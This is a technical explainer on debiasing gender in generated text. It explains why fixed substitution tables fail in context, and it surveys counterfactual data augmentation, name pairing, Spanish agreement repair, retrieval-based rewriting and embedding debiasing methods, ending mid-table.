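# Why replacing gendered words one for one fails to debias generated text, and how latent representations choose replacements in context

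## Why one gendered word needs several replacements

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write by predicting which word is likely to come next. They learn these likelihoods from human-written text, including its associations between gender and other traits. A model asked for a story about a nurse may use "she" almost every time, even if the request didn't specify a gender. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) points out that small differences in wording can affect who comes across as competent or caring. Debiasing generated text means changing the text or the model so that gender no longer carries such associations, or no longer shows.

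The two common aims are neutralising, which changes "the man" to "the person", and swapping, which changes "the man" to "the woman". *GeNRe* (2025), which describes a rewriting system for French, counts both as gender rewriting, along with inclusive forms. Neutralising suits a text about someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Swapping is mostly used to make counterfactual text, a copy in which a person's gender changes and everything else is meant to stay the same. Developers add such copies to training data, which *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) calls counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). Auditors feed both versions to a model to see whether its answers differ.

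The simplest tool for either aim is a substitution table, a list that gives each word exactly one replacement, whatever the sentence. Anyone can read the list, and applying it takes almost no compute. It works very well for a word like "fireman", because "firefighter" fits nearly everywhere, but "man" is harder to replace.

### "Man" in five sentences

The counterpart of a gendered word is the wording that should appear in its place in a particular sentence. It may be another word, a rephrasing, or the original word unchanged. These invented sentences use "man" in five ways.

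| Use of "man" | Sentence | Neutral counterpart | Swapped counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed individual | A man left this parcel. | A person left this parcel. | A woman left this parcel. |
| Humankind | Man has always feared the dark. | Humans have always feared the dark. | No change |
| Verb | Ana will man the desk. | Ana will staff the desk. | No change |
| Set phrase | The registrar declared them man and wife. | The registrar declared them married. | No change |
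| Sex matters | The trial measured how often a man over 60 gets prostate cancer. | No change | No change |

A table that maps "man" to "person" works for the parcel sentence but fails on the other four. "Person has always feared the dark" is bad English, and fixing it means changing the verb too. "Ana will person the desk" is worse. "Person and wife" hides one spouse's gender but not the other's. (Style guides usually recommend "husband and wife", which treats the spouses equally but still states both genders.) The prostate sentence is the dangerous one because the output reads naturally. A rate per man is different from a rate per person, but a reader who sees only the edited sentence can't tell that the rate is now wrong.

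*Effective Communication About Pregnancy, Birth, Lactation, Breastfeeding and Newborn Care* (Gribble, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) reports that Australia's Department of Health made this kind of error when it used find-and-replace to change "women" to "people" in a document on COVID-19. The research had compared pregnant women with other women. The new wording compared them with non-pregnant people, a group that includes men, who fall more severely ill, so the statistics on severity became wrong. Gribble and colleagues are advocates in an ongoing dispute about the language of maternity care. *A qualitative systematic review of the implications of desexed language* sets out the reply of Pezaro and colleagues, who prefer "pregnant people" and argue that sexed terms create barriers to care for transgender and gender-diverse patients. The statistical error doesn't depend on which side is right,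 because the new wording changed the group being compared.

Swapping gendered words can also contradict facts. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about menopause produces a man with hot flashes, which *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives as an example of a nonsensical swap. Sometimes a sensible swap exists but requires changes that no word list would contain. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting first-person stories of family quarrels. In one example, a male narrator has a pregnant wife. When the narrator becomes a woman with a husband, she must also become the pregnant one, so "My wife said she was feeling exhausted" becomes "I said I was feeling exhausted". Where no coherent version exists, the instructions call for the reply "shift not logical". Such cases can be rare. Young and Matthews (2026),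 in *EQUITRIAGE*, swapped the patient's gender in 9,368 emergency-room cases and had to set aside only 22 as tied to one sex, though they had excluded obstetric cases beforehand.

### Pronouns and the words around them

Pronouns can need several replacements for grammatical reasons. "Her" can be a possessive or an object, and each use has a different neutral form. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) contrasts "This is her pen", which needs "their", with "This pen belongs to her", which needs "them". Similarly, "his book" becomes "their book", but "The book is his" becomes "The book is theirs". The same problem arises when a table is used to swap genders. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example "her teacher was proud of her", which becomes "his teacher was proud of him". A table with a single entry for "her" would get one of the two wrong.

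The opposite direction, from neutral pronouns to gendered ones, is easy because "they", "them", "their" and "theirs" each have one grammatical role. *GATE X-E* (2024) uses this to recover the right gendered pronoun from the neutral one. A lookup table is enough, provided someone has first separated singular "they" from plural.

Swapping the genders in "A man says he's lost his hat" takes only three substitutions from the table, giving "A woman says she's lost her hat". In a neutral version, "man" becomes "person" and "his" becomes "their", but "he's" could become "they're" or "they've". Here it means "he has", so the result is "A person says they've lost their hat". Without "his hat", "he's lost" more likely means that he cannot find his way, and "he's" should become "they're". The verb "says" stays the same because its subject is "a person", but if the sentence began with "He says", that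 would become "They say".

The rule-based rewriter in *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) wrongly turned "He's worked" into "They are worked". Sun and colleagues illustrate the verb problem with "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", where "grows" must become "grow" but "is" must not change. A program has to find the subject of each verb to get this right. Sun and colleagues therefore added a parser, which works out how the words of a sentence depend on one another. They also used a language model to choose between candidates such as "their" and "them" by picking the more probable sentence. Vanmassenhove and colleagues used a parser to distinguish the two uses of "her" and of "his", and relied on a grammar checker for the verbs.

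On 500 test sentences, the algorithm of Sun and colleagues left 0.63% of words wrong, compared with 12.40% in the unchanged originals. The rules of Vanmassenhove and colleagues failed on 21 of 3,167 artificial test sentences. Pronoun grammar in simple English sentences is close to solved. But these programs use the rest of the sentence to choose replacements, so they are no longer substitution tables, and Sun and colleagues left out sentences with more than one person in them. Other languages require more changes. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) notes that replacing "el" with "la" in Spanish is only a start, because "ingeniero" and "experto" must change their endings too.

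### Why no table can be right every time

A substitution table is a function f(w) that returns one replacement for each word w. In all the examples, the right replacement is a function g(w, c) of both the word and its context c, meaning the rest of the sentence and sometimes the text before it. If two contexts need different replacements, so that g(w, c₁) ≠ g(w, c₂), any table will be wrong in at least one of them, because f(w) has only one value.

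How often it errs depends on how the answers are spread. Let p(a | w) be the share of uses of w for which a is the right answer. A table that always returns a is right in exactly that share of cases, so the best choice is the commonest right answer, and

lowest possible error rate for w = 1 − max p(a | w), with the maximum taken over all answers a.

In a hypothetical sample of 100 uses of "man", 60 need "person", 15 need "humans", 12 should stay unchanged, 8 need "staff" and 5 need "married". The best one-for-one table replaces "man" with "person" every time and is wrong 40 times. Adding more words to the table or compiling it more carefully would not reduce these errors, because the table allows only one replacement for "man".

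Real shares are hard to find, partly because someone would have to decide what is right in each sentence. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert, 2026) offers indirect evidence. The study took sentences from general fiction containing "man" or "men", removed the uses that mean humankind, then hid the word and had a language model guess it. The guesses were male 41.7% of the time, neutral 27.7% and female 8.2%. For "the last man in the world", the model's top guess was "person", with a probability of 0.727. The model was guessing what the writer wrote, not what an editor should write, so the percentages cannot go into the formula. But they suggest that even when "man" simply means a person, the kind of word that fits varies widely from sentence to sentence.

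A table can make fewer errors than the bound suggests when a use has several acceptable answers. For example, "anyone over 60 who has a prostate" would also keep the trial's figure correct. The table's best entry is then the one acceptable in the most uses, and the error rate falls. Adding whole phrases, such as "man and wife", or separate entries for nouns and verbs brings in a little context, and the bound then applies only to the uses that this context fails to separate. For some purposes, the errors are also few. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a check of 500 sentences swapped by dictionary, of which 22 (4.4%) were incorrect. Most had a pronoun that did not match a name, as in "Onelki Garcia had another interesting outing as she only allowed 1 hit". That error rate may well be tolerable for bulk training data, but it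 is too high for a hospital leaflet.

A low error rate can also mislead. In the swapping column above, "no change" is correct four times out of five, so a replacement table with no entry for "man" scores 80% on those sentences without swapping any genders.

### Three kinds of failure

The bound counts only wrong counterparts, such as "person the desk", but a method can choose every counterpart correctly and still break something else in the sentence. Sun and colleagues' algorithm produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" after the parser misread the second verb. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) neutralises "She gave him her umbrella" to "They gave them their umbrella". The sentence is grammatical and each pronoun is correct, but the reader can no longer tell whose umbrella it was.

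The other kind of failure is leakage, gender information that remains after the obvious gendered words are gone. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, pronouns and titles from online biographies. A classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) could still predict the person's gender with 65.5 to 68.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They compare the deletion to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, which hides the candidate but lets the jury hear the candidate's shoes.

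Text written by language models also reveals gender without explicitly gendered words. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, trained a classifier on stories and news items by 12 language models. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text about a woman above a random text about a man; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On full texts it scored at least 0.992. Deleting names and direct gender terms cut the English score by 0.230 to 0.365, leaving it above guesswork. The French score fell by at most 0.037, because French nouns and adjectives also carry gender. Some of the remaining signal comes from the plot. In one pair of stories about children playing at law, the girl holds court in her treehouse and the boy at his school's career day.

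People pick up such cues as readily as classifiers do. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026), 304 people in the United States rated 316 descriptions like "short hair". They associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others.

Claims of leakage need a check against the right baseline, though. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) report up to 68% accuracy at predicting gender from letters after replacing gendered words using a word table. But 69% of the letters were for men, so a program that always answered "male" would do about as well, and the accuracy figure alone cannot establish leakage.

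### From words to vectors

A method that avoids the bound must use context, which language models encode in vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, and one that a model uses internally to encode a word or passage is called a latent representation. The simpler kind, a static embedding, gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while a contextual representation changes with the surrounding text. De-Arteaga and colleagues used both kinds. One of their classifiers averaged static vectors, and another read each biography forwards and backwards to compute a new vector for each word from the words on both sides.

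The word "man" refers to a male person in "Call the man" and to an action in "Man the desk". A simplified vector for the word could have just two numbers, the first for "male person" and the second for "action". (Real vectors are far longer, and their numbers don't have such clear labels.) A static embedding might give "man" the vector (0.9, 0.1) in both sentences, while a contextual representation might give it (0.9, 0.1) in the first and (0.1, 0.8) in the second. A rule that uses only the static vector still depends on the word alone, so in the invented example it still errs at least 40 times in 100. With a contextual vector, the rule can return "person" in the first sentence and "staff" in the second.

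That possibility does not guarantee a good choice. Liu and colleagues also tested a line spoken by a character in Joanna Russ's novel *The Female Man*, "Does it count if you love men's bodies but hate men's minds?" The model's top guess was "women", at 0.521, when the first "men" was hidden, and "men", at 0.769, when the second was hidden. No table could produce two different answers for the same word in one sentence. But the difference follows an old habit in English prose of treating the desirable body as a woman's, so a replacement chosen in context can bring back the association that the edit was supposed to remove.

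Contextual vectors also encode gender from the words that an editor leaves in place. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), a classifier identified gender from a model's internal representation of biographies with 90.7% accuracy before gendered words were removed and 68.8% after. Concept erasure is appealing because it edits the representation itself so that a given class of classifier can no longer detect the attribute.

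### Four tests

The same four tests apply to replacement tables and latent methods. You et al. asked human raters about the first two. The other two concern the reader of the text and the person responsible for it.

1. Is the gender signal gone, or changed as intended? A count of gendered words catches the obvious failures, and the table that does nothing fails at once. Leakage takes a classifier or human readers to detect.
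2. Is the meaning kept? The rate in the prostate trial must stay true, and the umbrella must keep its owner.
3. Is the text fluent? This can pull against neutrality. Alexander and colleagues considered "they" for their letters, feared for the grammar, and turned every male term into its female equivalent instead. The letters stayed readable, and every applicant became "she".
4. Can a person check what the method changed? Here the table is hard to beat, since each edit traces back to a line that anyone can read. An edit to a vector of several hundred numbers has no such line, and a checker has to compare the two texts word by word.

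## Swapping word pairs in training text

A substitution table has its best chance in training data, where nobody reads the sentences it produces. A language model learns from how often words occur together across millions of sentences, so a few bad ones should do little harm. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) relies on this. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, in which Kaiji Lu and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, defines it for a dataset D of pairs (x, y). Here x is a text and y is the answer that a model should learn to give for it. If c(x) is the same text with the genders swapped, the augmented dataset is

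D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}.

The original and its swapped copy have the same answer y. If "the doctor" and "he" refer to the same person in the original, then "the doctor" and "she" do in the copy, so the training data links "the doctor" to both pronouns equally often.

The simplest way to swap word pairs, the naive swap, replaces every listed word with its partner. Lu and colleagues' hand-picked list has more than a hundred pairs. Most are obvious, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen", but "governor" becomes "matron" and "tutors" become "governesses". These two swaps change the job as well as the gender.

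The grammatical version uses part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, to decide whether "her" becomes "his" or "him". It also leaves a gendered word alone if the word refers to the same person as a proper name, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth". The dataset in the main experiment already had labels for parts of speech and for which words refer to the same person. On ordinary text, a program would have to work these out from the surrounding words, so the grammatical version needs more than a table of word pairs.

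### Less bias at almost no cost

The main experiment was on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. A biased system links "doctor" to "he" more readily than to "she". To measure this, Lu and colleagues put 64 occupations into 20 template sentences, such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late". They compared the system's score s for the link between the occupation and "he" with its score for the same link in the "she" version:

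occupation bias = average over occupations of | average over templates of (s_he − s_she) |.

A system that treats both pronouns alike scores 0. Embedding debiasing, the method compared with CDA, removes a gender component from the static word vectors the system starts with. F1 measures accuracy and has a maximum of 100.

| Training | Occupation bias | Change | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.00 | – | 67.20 |
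| Embedding debiasing | 2.03 | −32% | 67.10 |
| CDA, grammatical version | 1.03 | −66% | 67.40 |
| Both | 0.51 | −83% | 67.10 |

CDA using a word list with two exceptions removed two-thirds of the bias, twice as much as embedding debiasing, and barely changed accuracy. Combining the two methods worked on this system but left more bias than CDA alone on a second system, which adjusted its word vectors during training. CDA alone cut the second system's bias from 2.95 to 0.93. Adding vector debiasing both before and after training left a bias of 2.89 in favour of women.

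In a further test, on a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, the naive swap reduced bias by 85% and the grammatical version by 46%. Bias here was the difference in how likely an occupation was after "He is a" and after "She is a". Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text, rose from 83.39 to 83.63 with the naive swap and to 84.03 with the grammatical version, though Lu and colleagues suspect that the small difference between the two versions was chance.

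The gap in bias is less likely to be due to chance, but it partly reflects the test's design. Its templates pair "he" with "she" using the same naive swap, so the naive training data matches exactly what the test measures. The grammatical version also leaves most sentences about named people unchanged, and an encyclopedia has many such sentences.

### Names need partners too

The exception for names can even strengthen a bias. *It's All in the Name*, by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, gives the example of a text about a man called Tom, "a successful and powerful executive". Since "he" refers to Tom, the grammatical version copies the text unchanged. The augmented data then links "he" to "executive" twice.

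Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swapped names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent first names of each gender from US Social Security records and gave each a fixed partner, matched on both frequency and how exclusively the name belonged to one gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair "Taylor", which both men and women use, with "John", so that a male Taylor would become a male John. Matching on exclusiveness alone might pair "James" with the rare "Sybil", which would then appear mostly in contexts where "James" had been and become a new marker of masculinity. An algorithm found the set of pairs with the smallest total difference. A second program detected which words were being used as names, so that "rose" would not be swapped when it meant the flower.

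This fix still uses a table, but a much larger one. It works because a sentence about Tom doesn't require any particular woman's name as the replacement. However, it turns a true report about a real executive into one about someone who doesn't exist. That matters little for collecting word statistics, but a newspaper couldn't print the result.

A second change is counterfactual data substitution. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) keeps each original document alongside its swapped copy, so almost every word occurs an even number of times, which never happens in natural text. Substitution instead gives each document a 50% chance of having all its gendered words swapped and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Swapping whole documents prevents a person's gender from changing partway through the text.

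To test the combination, they trained static embeddings on news text and measured how much more closely male words were associated with maths, and female words with art, than the reverse. The effect size was 1.32 in untreated text, where 0 means no association. It was 1.16 with the grammatical version of CDA, 0.67 with the naive swap and −0.19 with name pairs and substitution. This fits the argument about Tom, because the grammatical version, which exempts names, reduced the association less than the naive swap did. But the naive swap did not outperform the grammatical version on Wikipedia, where even name pairs with substitution only reduced the effect size from 1.64 to 1.05.

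Bias also shows in words with no explicit gender. "Football" and "business" can be close together in embeddings because both occur near masculine words. In untreated embeddings, such words cluster by gender. Swapping name pairs reduced the purity of these clusters by 49% on average. No earlier version of CDA had reduced it, but much of the bias remained.

### Agreement requires a search

In Spanish, a longer list would not be enough, because swapping one noun can require changes to several other words. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, by Zmigrod and colleagues, describes a repair in four steps:

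1. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, and a tagger labels its gender and number.
2. The program changes the gender of one noun, for example from "ingeniero" to "ingeniera".
3. It works out which other words must change gender.
4. A separate model produces the new forms, such as "experta" for "experto".

In the third step, the program searches for the combination of genders with the highest score. The score is the product of one factor for each link and one for each word. A link's factor is high if the two words agree as the language requires, which the program learns from annotated sentences. To keep the edit as small as possible, a word's factor is α, a number greater than 1, if the word keeps its gender, and 1 if its gender changes.

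Making the noun feminine in "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled") may require changing "el", "alemán" and "experto", which gives eight combinations. Suppose a link scores 10 if its words agree and 1 if they don't, and each unchanged word multiplies the score by α, which is 2.7 here, about the value in the experiments. Changing all three words scores 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Leaving "alemán" masculine scores 10 × 10 × 2.7 = 270, and leaving all three masculine scores about 20. The program therefore changes all three and writes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Twenty such words would give over a million combinations, so the program combines partial scores along the parser's tree instead of trying each combination.

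The method does poorly on "Él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("He is an engineer and a writer"). Two nouns joined by "y" can describe different people, so the link between them is weak evidence that their genders should match. If that link scores 1 either way, leaving "escritor" masculine scores 2.7 and changing it scores 1. The program would need information about whether both nouns describe the same person. Zmigrod and colleagues left that information out because it would add loops to the tree, and their search would no longer be guaranteed to find the best combination.

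In a test on 136 Spanish sentences that native speakers had rewritten by hand, the method found about 74% of the needed gender changes, compared with 51% for fixed rules that matched articles and adjectives to nouns. Around 90% of the words in its output had the right form. Across four languages, training on the converted text reduced stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average, without making their output less grammatical.

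Neutralising gendered words has the same problem. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, tried to remove gender from the words around nouns in Italian and German training text. One method was to change all these words to their masculine forms. But the German article "eine", which is usually feminine, also has a rare masculine reading, so the program left it unchanged and it still marked nouns as feminine. In Italian, the program could not match "delle" to its masculine partner "dei" because its dictionary listed the two under different base forms. Gonen and colleagues had to correct such entries by hand.

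### How many bad sentences are too many

Each of these repairs makes the swap more accurate, but many developers choose to tolerate the errors. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) always changes "his" to "her", although "The book is his" needs "hers", because such cases are rare enough to accept. For the translated side of its data, where grammatical agreement matters, it uses the search method of Zmigrod and colleagues.

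The best evidence for this tolerance comes from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022). Gupta and colleagues checked 500 swapped sentences by hand and found 22 wrong (4.4%). Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. They trained a small language model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, and added dictionary-swapped copies to the training text. They then had the model continue prompts about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who". For each group of professions, they counted male and female continuations and divided the smaller count by the larger, so 1 means perfect balance.

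Adding the swapped text raised the average from 0.492 to 0.748, while perplexity barely changed, from 40.88 to 40.93. The average reached 0.901, with a perplexity of 41.73, when the small model also learned from the larger model's predictions for both the original and the swapped text. Gender balance therefore improved greatly even though roughly one swapped sentence in 23 was wrong. But the improvement did not carry over to tests of the models' embeddings or to classifying biographies by occupation. Human raters also rated the quality of a fairer model's text slightly lower than that of the original model's, at 2.71 against 3.01 out of 6.

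Most of the 22 errors were avoidable. In the baseball sentence about Onelki Garcia, the dictionary changed "he" to "she" but listed no counterpart for the name. The grammatical version of CDA would have left "he" unchanged, and a name table that covered "Onelki" would have changed both the name and the pronoun.

False sentences are harder to avoid. The swapped sentence about a man having hot flashes at menopause is grammatical and has no mismatched name, so a parser can't detect that it is biologically wrong. The sentence also shows why an average error rate can mislead. Sentences about menopause are such a small part of a web corpus that they hardly affect the 4.4%, but nearly all the swapped ones are wrong. After CDA, about half of the corpus's sentences on people going through menopause would describe men, and a model trained on them would learn an even split between the sexes. That may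 not matter in a model that completes sentences about animators, but in one that answers medical questions, the training would have introduced a fault.

Errors matter even more in text that people read than in training text. CDA keeps the correct original alongside each faulty copy, and training averages over both. In an edited leaflet, the new sentence replaces the original, so a patient may act on an error. If each of a leaflet's 40 swapped sentences independently has a 4.4% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is 1.8 and the chance of at least one is 83%.

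### Tables in newer systems

Those experiments used models far smaller than today's, and current language models can do some of the work that once needed a parser. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) argue for replacing the word list with learned rewriters, partly because a list misses every gendered word that is not in it. Two newer systems keep the list but don't treat its output as final.

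The first is a pipeline from December 2025, which Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built to balance training data by gender, age or religion. It skips any sentence that contains a year or a word such as "president" or "war", since a swap there could falsify history. For the rest, the word list supplies several candidates. A language model picks the one that fits best in 80% of cases, and the program picks at random in the other 20% to keep some variety. A language model then compares the new sentence with the original and rejects it if it is ungrammatical or false. The instructions for this check include "The man is pregnant" as a sentence to reject. (Some transgender men do become pregnant, so even that verdict depends on who the sentence is about.)

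In one example from the age data, a retired player's remark about missing the fans, "especially the kids", became "especially the over-70s" with the older method and "especially the elderly" with the new one. The choice of candidates made the second version better English, but both versions change what the player said.

One person checked 100 sentences for gender and judged 77% of the pipeline's decisions correct, compared with 40% for a baseline that used a word list and part-of-speech tags. The baseline's result is not comparable to the 4.4% error rate of Gupta and colleagues, because Görge and colleagues describe the baseline as choosing at random among candidates, which a table of fixed pairs does not do. Rightly leaving a sentence alone also counted as a correct decision, and the pipeline changed only 16% of the sentences, against 38% for the baseline.

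Better sentences did not reliably produce a less biased model. Görge and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on the swapped text. On a benchmark of biased Reddit comments, where 0 is ideal, the model's score improved from −4.75 to −1.55. But further training on the original text improved it more, to −1.16, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the swaps. Many earlier studies had left out this comparison.

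The swaps did have an effect on a simpler test, in which the model completed sentences about occupations. Training on swapped rather than unswapped text reduced the imbalance between male and female completions from 0.30 to 0.03 for stereotypically male jobs, but increased it from 0.10 to 0.24 for stereotypically female jobs. The pipeline had only changed male words into female ones, because male words were more common, and the model wrote more about women for both groups of jobs. The original form of CDA swaps in both directions, which helps prevent this.

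The second system, DebiasRAG, moves the table from the training data to the moment when a model answers a request. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debias RAG*, start with a library of biased passages. When a request arrives, the system finds the passages most similar to it and replaces each word w by the rule

φ(w) = the listed partner of w, if it has one; otherwise w.

The system first swaps words using a substitution table. A rewriting step then smooths the result and keeps the most fluent version, measured by lowest perplexity. The system ranks the rewritten passages by relevance to the request and distance from the biased originals, then gives the best ones to the language model as context. The model needs no retraining. The user sees only the model's answer, so here too they don't see the table's mistakes directly.

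Llama 3 8B's score fell from 57.7 to 53.9 on the gender part of StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped continuation. The ideal score is 50. Its score for preferring meaningful continuations over unrelated ones also fell, from 99.6 to 92.2. Chu and colleagues used questions from StereoSet to tune the ranking, so the test is not fully independent.

DebiasRAG's sample outputs suggest that debiasing can replace a stereotype about women with one about men. Given "My mother came into the house", the original model continued with "She started cooking and cleaning", while the model with DebiasRAG wrote "She started drinking beer and playing pool". A perplexity filter is unlikely to reject the new sentence because it is fluent.

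## Finding replacements among static word vectors

A hand-written table has no entry for a word that its author forgot. Static embeddings can fill such gaps, because a program can calculate a partner for any word that has a vector. A training algorithm builds the vectors from which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar uses end up close together. Differences between vectors carry meaning too. For example,

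king − man + woman ≈ queen,

although nobody told the algorithm that kings and queens form a pair.

The same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* from a result on vectors trained on Google News articles. In the same vectors, the female counterpart of "doctor" was "nurse". After they reduced the gender bias in the vectors, it was "physician", which is better but still odd, since the obvious counterpart is "doctor" itself. The usual search can never leave a word unchanged because it excludes the starting word, which would otherwise often be the closest match.

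### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender by how far its vector points along a single gender direction, g. The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" gives a rough estimate of g, but a single pair is unreliable because words have several uses. They give the example of "man", which is also used in the exclamation "oh man!".

They therefore combined ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". If dᵢ is the difference between the two vectors in pair i, then g is the vector of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

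(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · d₁₀)².

The dot product a · b multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. For vectors of length 1, it measures similarity, and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This way of finding g is a form of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most.

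The method, known as hard debiasing, then treats two groups of words differently. If a word w is not gendered by definition, the program subtracts its component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, with "he" at (0.8, 0.6) and "she" at (−0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (1.6, 0), so g is (1, 0). If "nurse" is at (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to "she" is 0.96 and its similarity to "he" is 0. Its component along g is −0.6. Subtracting that leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0.6 to both pronouns. (An "engineer" at (0.6, 0.8) would land on the same point, but real vectors have hundreds of other dimensions to keep the two jobs apart.)

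For pairs that are gendered by definition, the program averages everything except gender and gives the two words equal and opposite gender values. If "grandfather" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "grandmother" is at (−0.6, 0.8), where the first number is gender, the second numbers average 0.7, and the words move to about (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7). After the gender value of "babysit" is set to zero, it is equally close to both words.

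Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that moving "grandfather" and "grandmother" into symmetrical positions loses a distinction between them. To "grandfather" a regulation means to exempt existing cases from a new rule, and "grandmother" has no such meaning. Because a single vector represents "grandfather" as both the relative and the verb, an edit that suits one sense can damage the other.

The method also needs a list of words that are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries. Words with several senses, such as "nursing", are hard to classify, because the profession has no gender but nursing a baby means breastfeeding. In such cases they used the definition of the most frequent sense. The list is therefore also a table, which labels each word either "gendered" or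 "neutral". Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, criticise such methods for applying one fixed operation to a word wherever it occurs. A fixed operation cannot separate a stereotype from gender information that a particular sentence needs.

### The bias that stays behind

Hard debiasing worked well when judged by analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 strongest analogies to "she" and "he" and showed each to ten raters. The share of analogies that at least half the raters saw as stereotyped fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed.

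However, words still clustered by gender after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from the original vectors and used a program to sort their debiased versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, which shows that leakage occurs in vectors as well as in text.

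The method also removed gender information that the vectors should have kept. *It's All in the Name* tested analogies that should still hold after any debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On vectors trained on news text, even the best variant tested raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1%.

Debiasing can remove more than one direction, since PCA produces a series of them, ordered by how much of the variation between word pairs each explains. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed these directions cumulatively from three static embeddings. The first explained about 48% of the variation and the first five nearly 80%. Removing the first alone reduced direct bias almost to zero. This was almost guaranteed, because direct bias is the size of a neutral word's component along the gender direction, which is what the method subtracts.

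Their other measurements are more informative. Associations between groups of words fell more slowly and unevenly, sometimes rising as the researchers removed more directions. The vectors also moved further from their original positions, and words tended to keep fewer of their nearest neighbours. A program that chooses replacements by distance depends on those neighbours, so removing more directions can make it choose worse words. Kresin and colleagues conclude that no single number of directions is best for every embedding and every measure.

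### Halfway between two genders

Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, tried to avoid this damage. They reasoned that a gender direction may also contain some of a word's other meaning, which subtraction then removes. They instead used an autoencoder, a neural network that turns its input into a code and learns to rebuild the input from that code. The input is one word's 300-number vector, and the code also has 300 numbers, 295 for meaning and 5 for gender.

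Training enforces the split. The two words of a pair like "king" and "queen" must have nearly the same meaning numbers, and a classifier must be able to tell them apart by their gender numbers. A second network tries to predict the gender numbers from the meaning numbers, while the autoencoder learns to make it fail. A neutral word such as "nurse" then goes through four steps:

1. The autoencoder turns the vector into meaning numbers and gender numbers.
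2. A generator reverses the gender numbers. If the classifier rated "nurse" at 0.2, on a scale from 0 for feminine to 1 for masculine, the new numbers should rate 0.8. The generator changes them as little as it can.
3. The autoencoder turns both versions back into word vectors, one with the original gender and one with the opposite gender.
4. The midpoint between these two vectors becomes the new vector for "nurse".

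In the two-number example, the opposite of "nurse" at (−0.6, 0.8) is (0.6, 0.8). Their midpoint is (0, 0.8), the same point subtraction gave before rescaling. The two methods can give different results when gender does not run along one straight line. Words gendered by definition, such as "king", keep their gender.

Shin and colleagues tested several versions on English vectors trained on Wikipedia. The table shows the version that scored best on the analogy test. Each of the test's 440 questions offers four word pairs, and the right answer is the pair that differs in gender by definition. The association score measures how strongly the vectors link gender with career and family words, and 0 is ideal. The last two columns show 18 people's average ratings of analogies made from the vectors, and higher is better.

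| Vectors | Right pair chosen | Career–family association | Free of gender bias | Makes sense |
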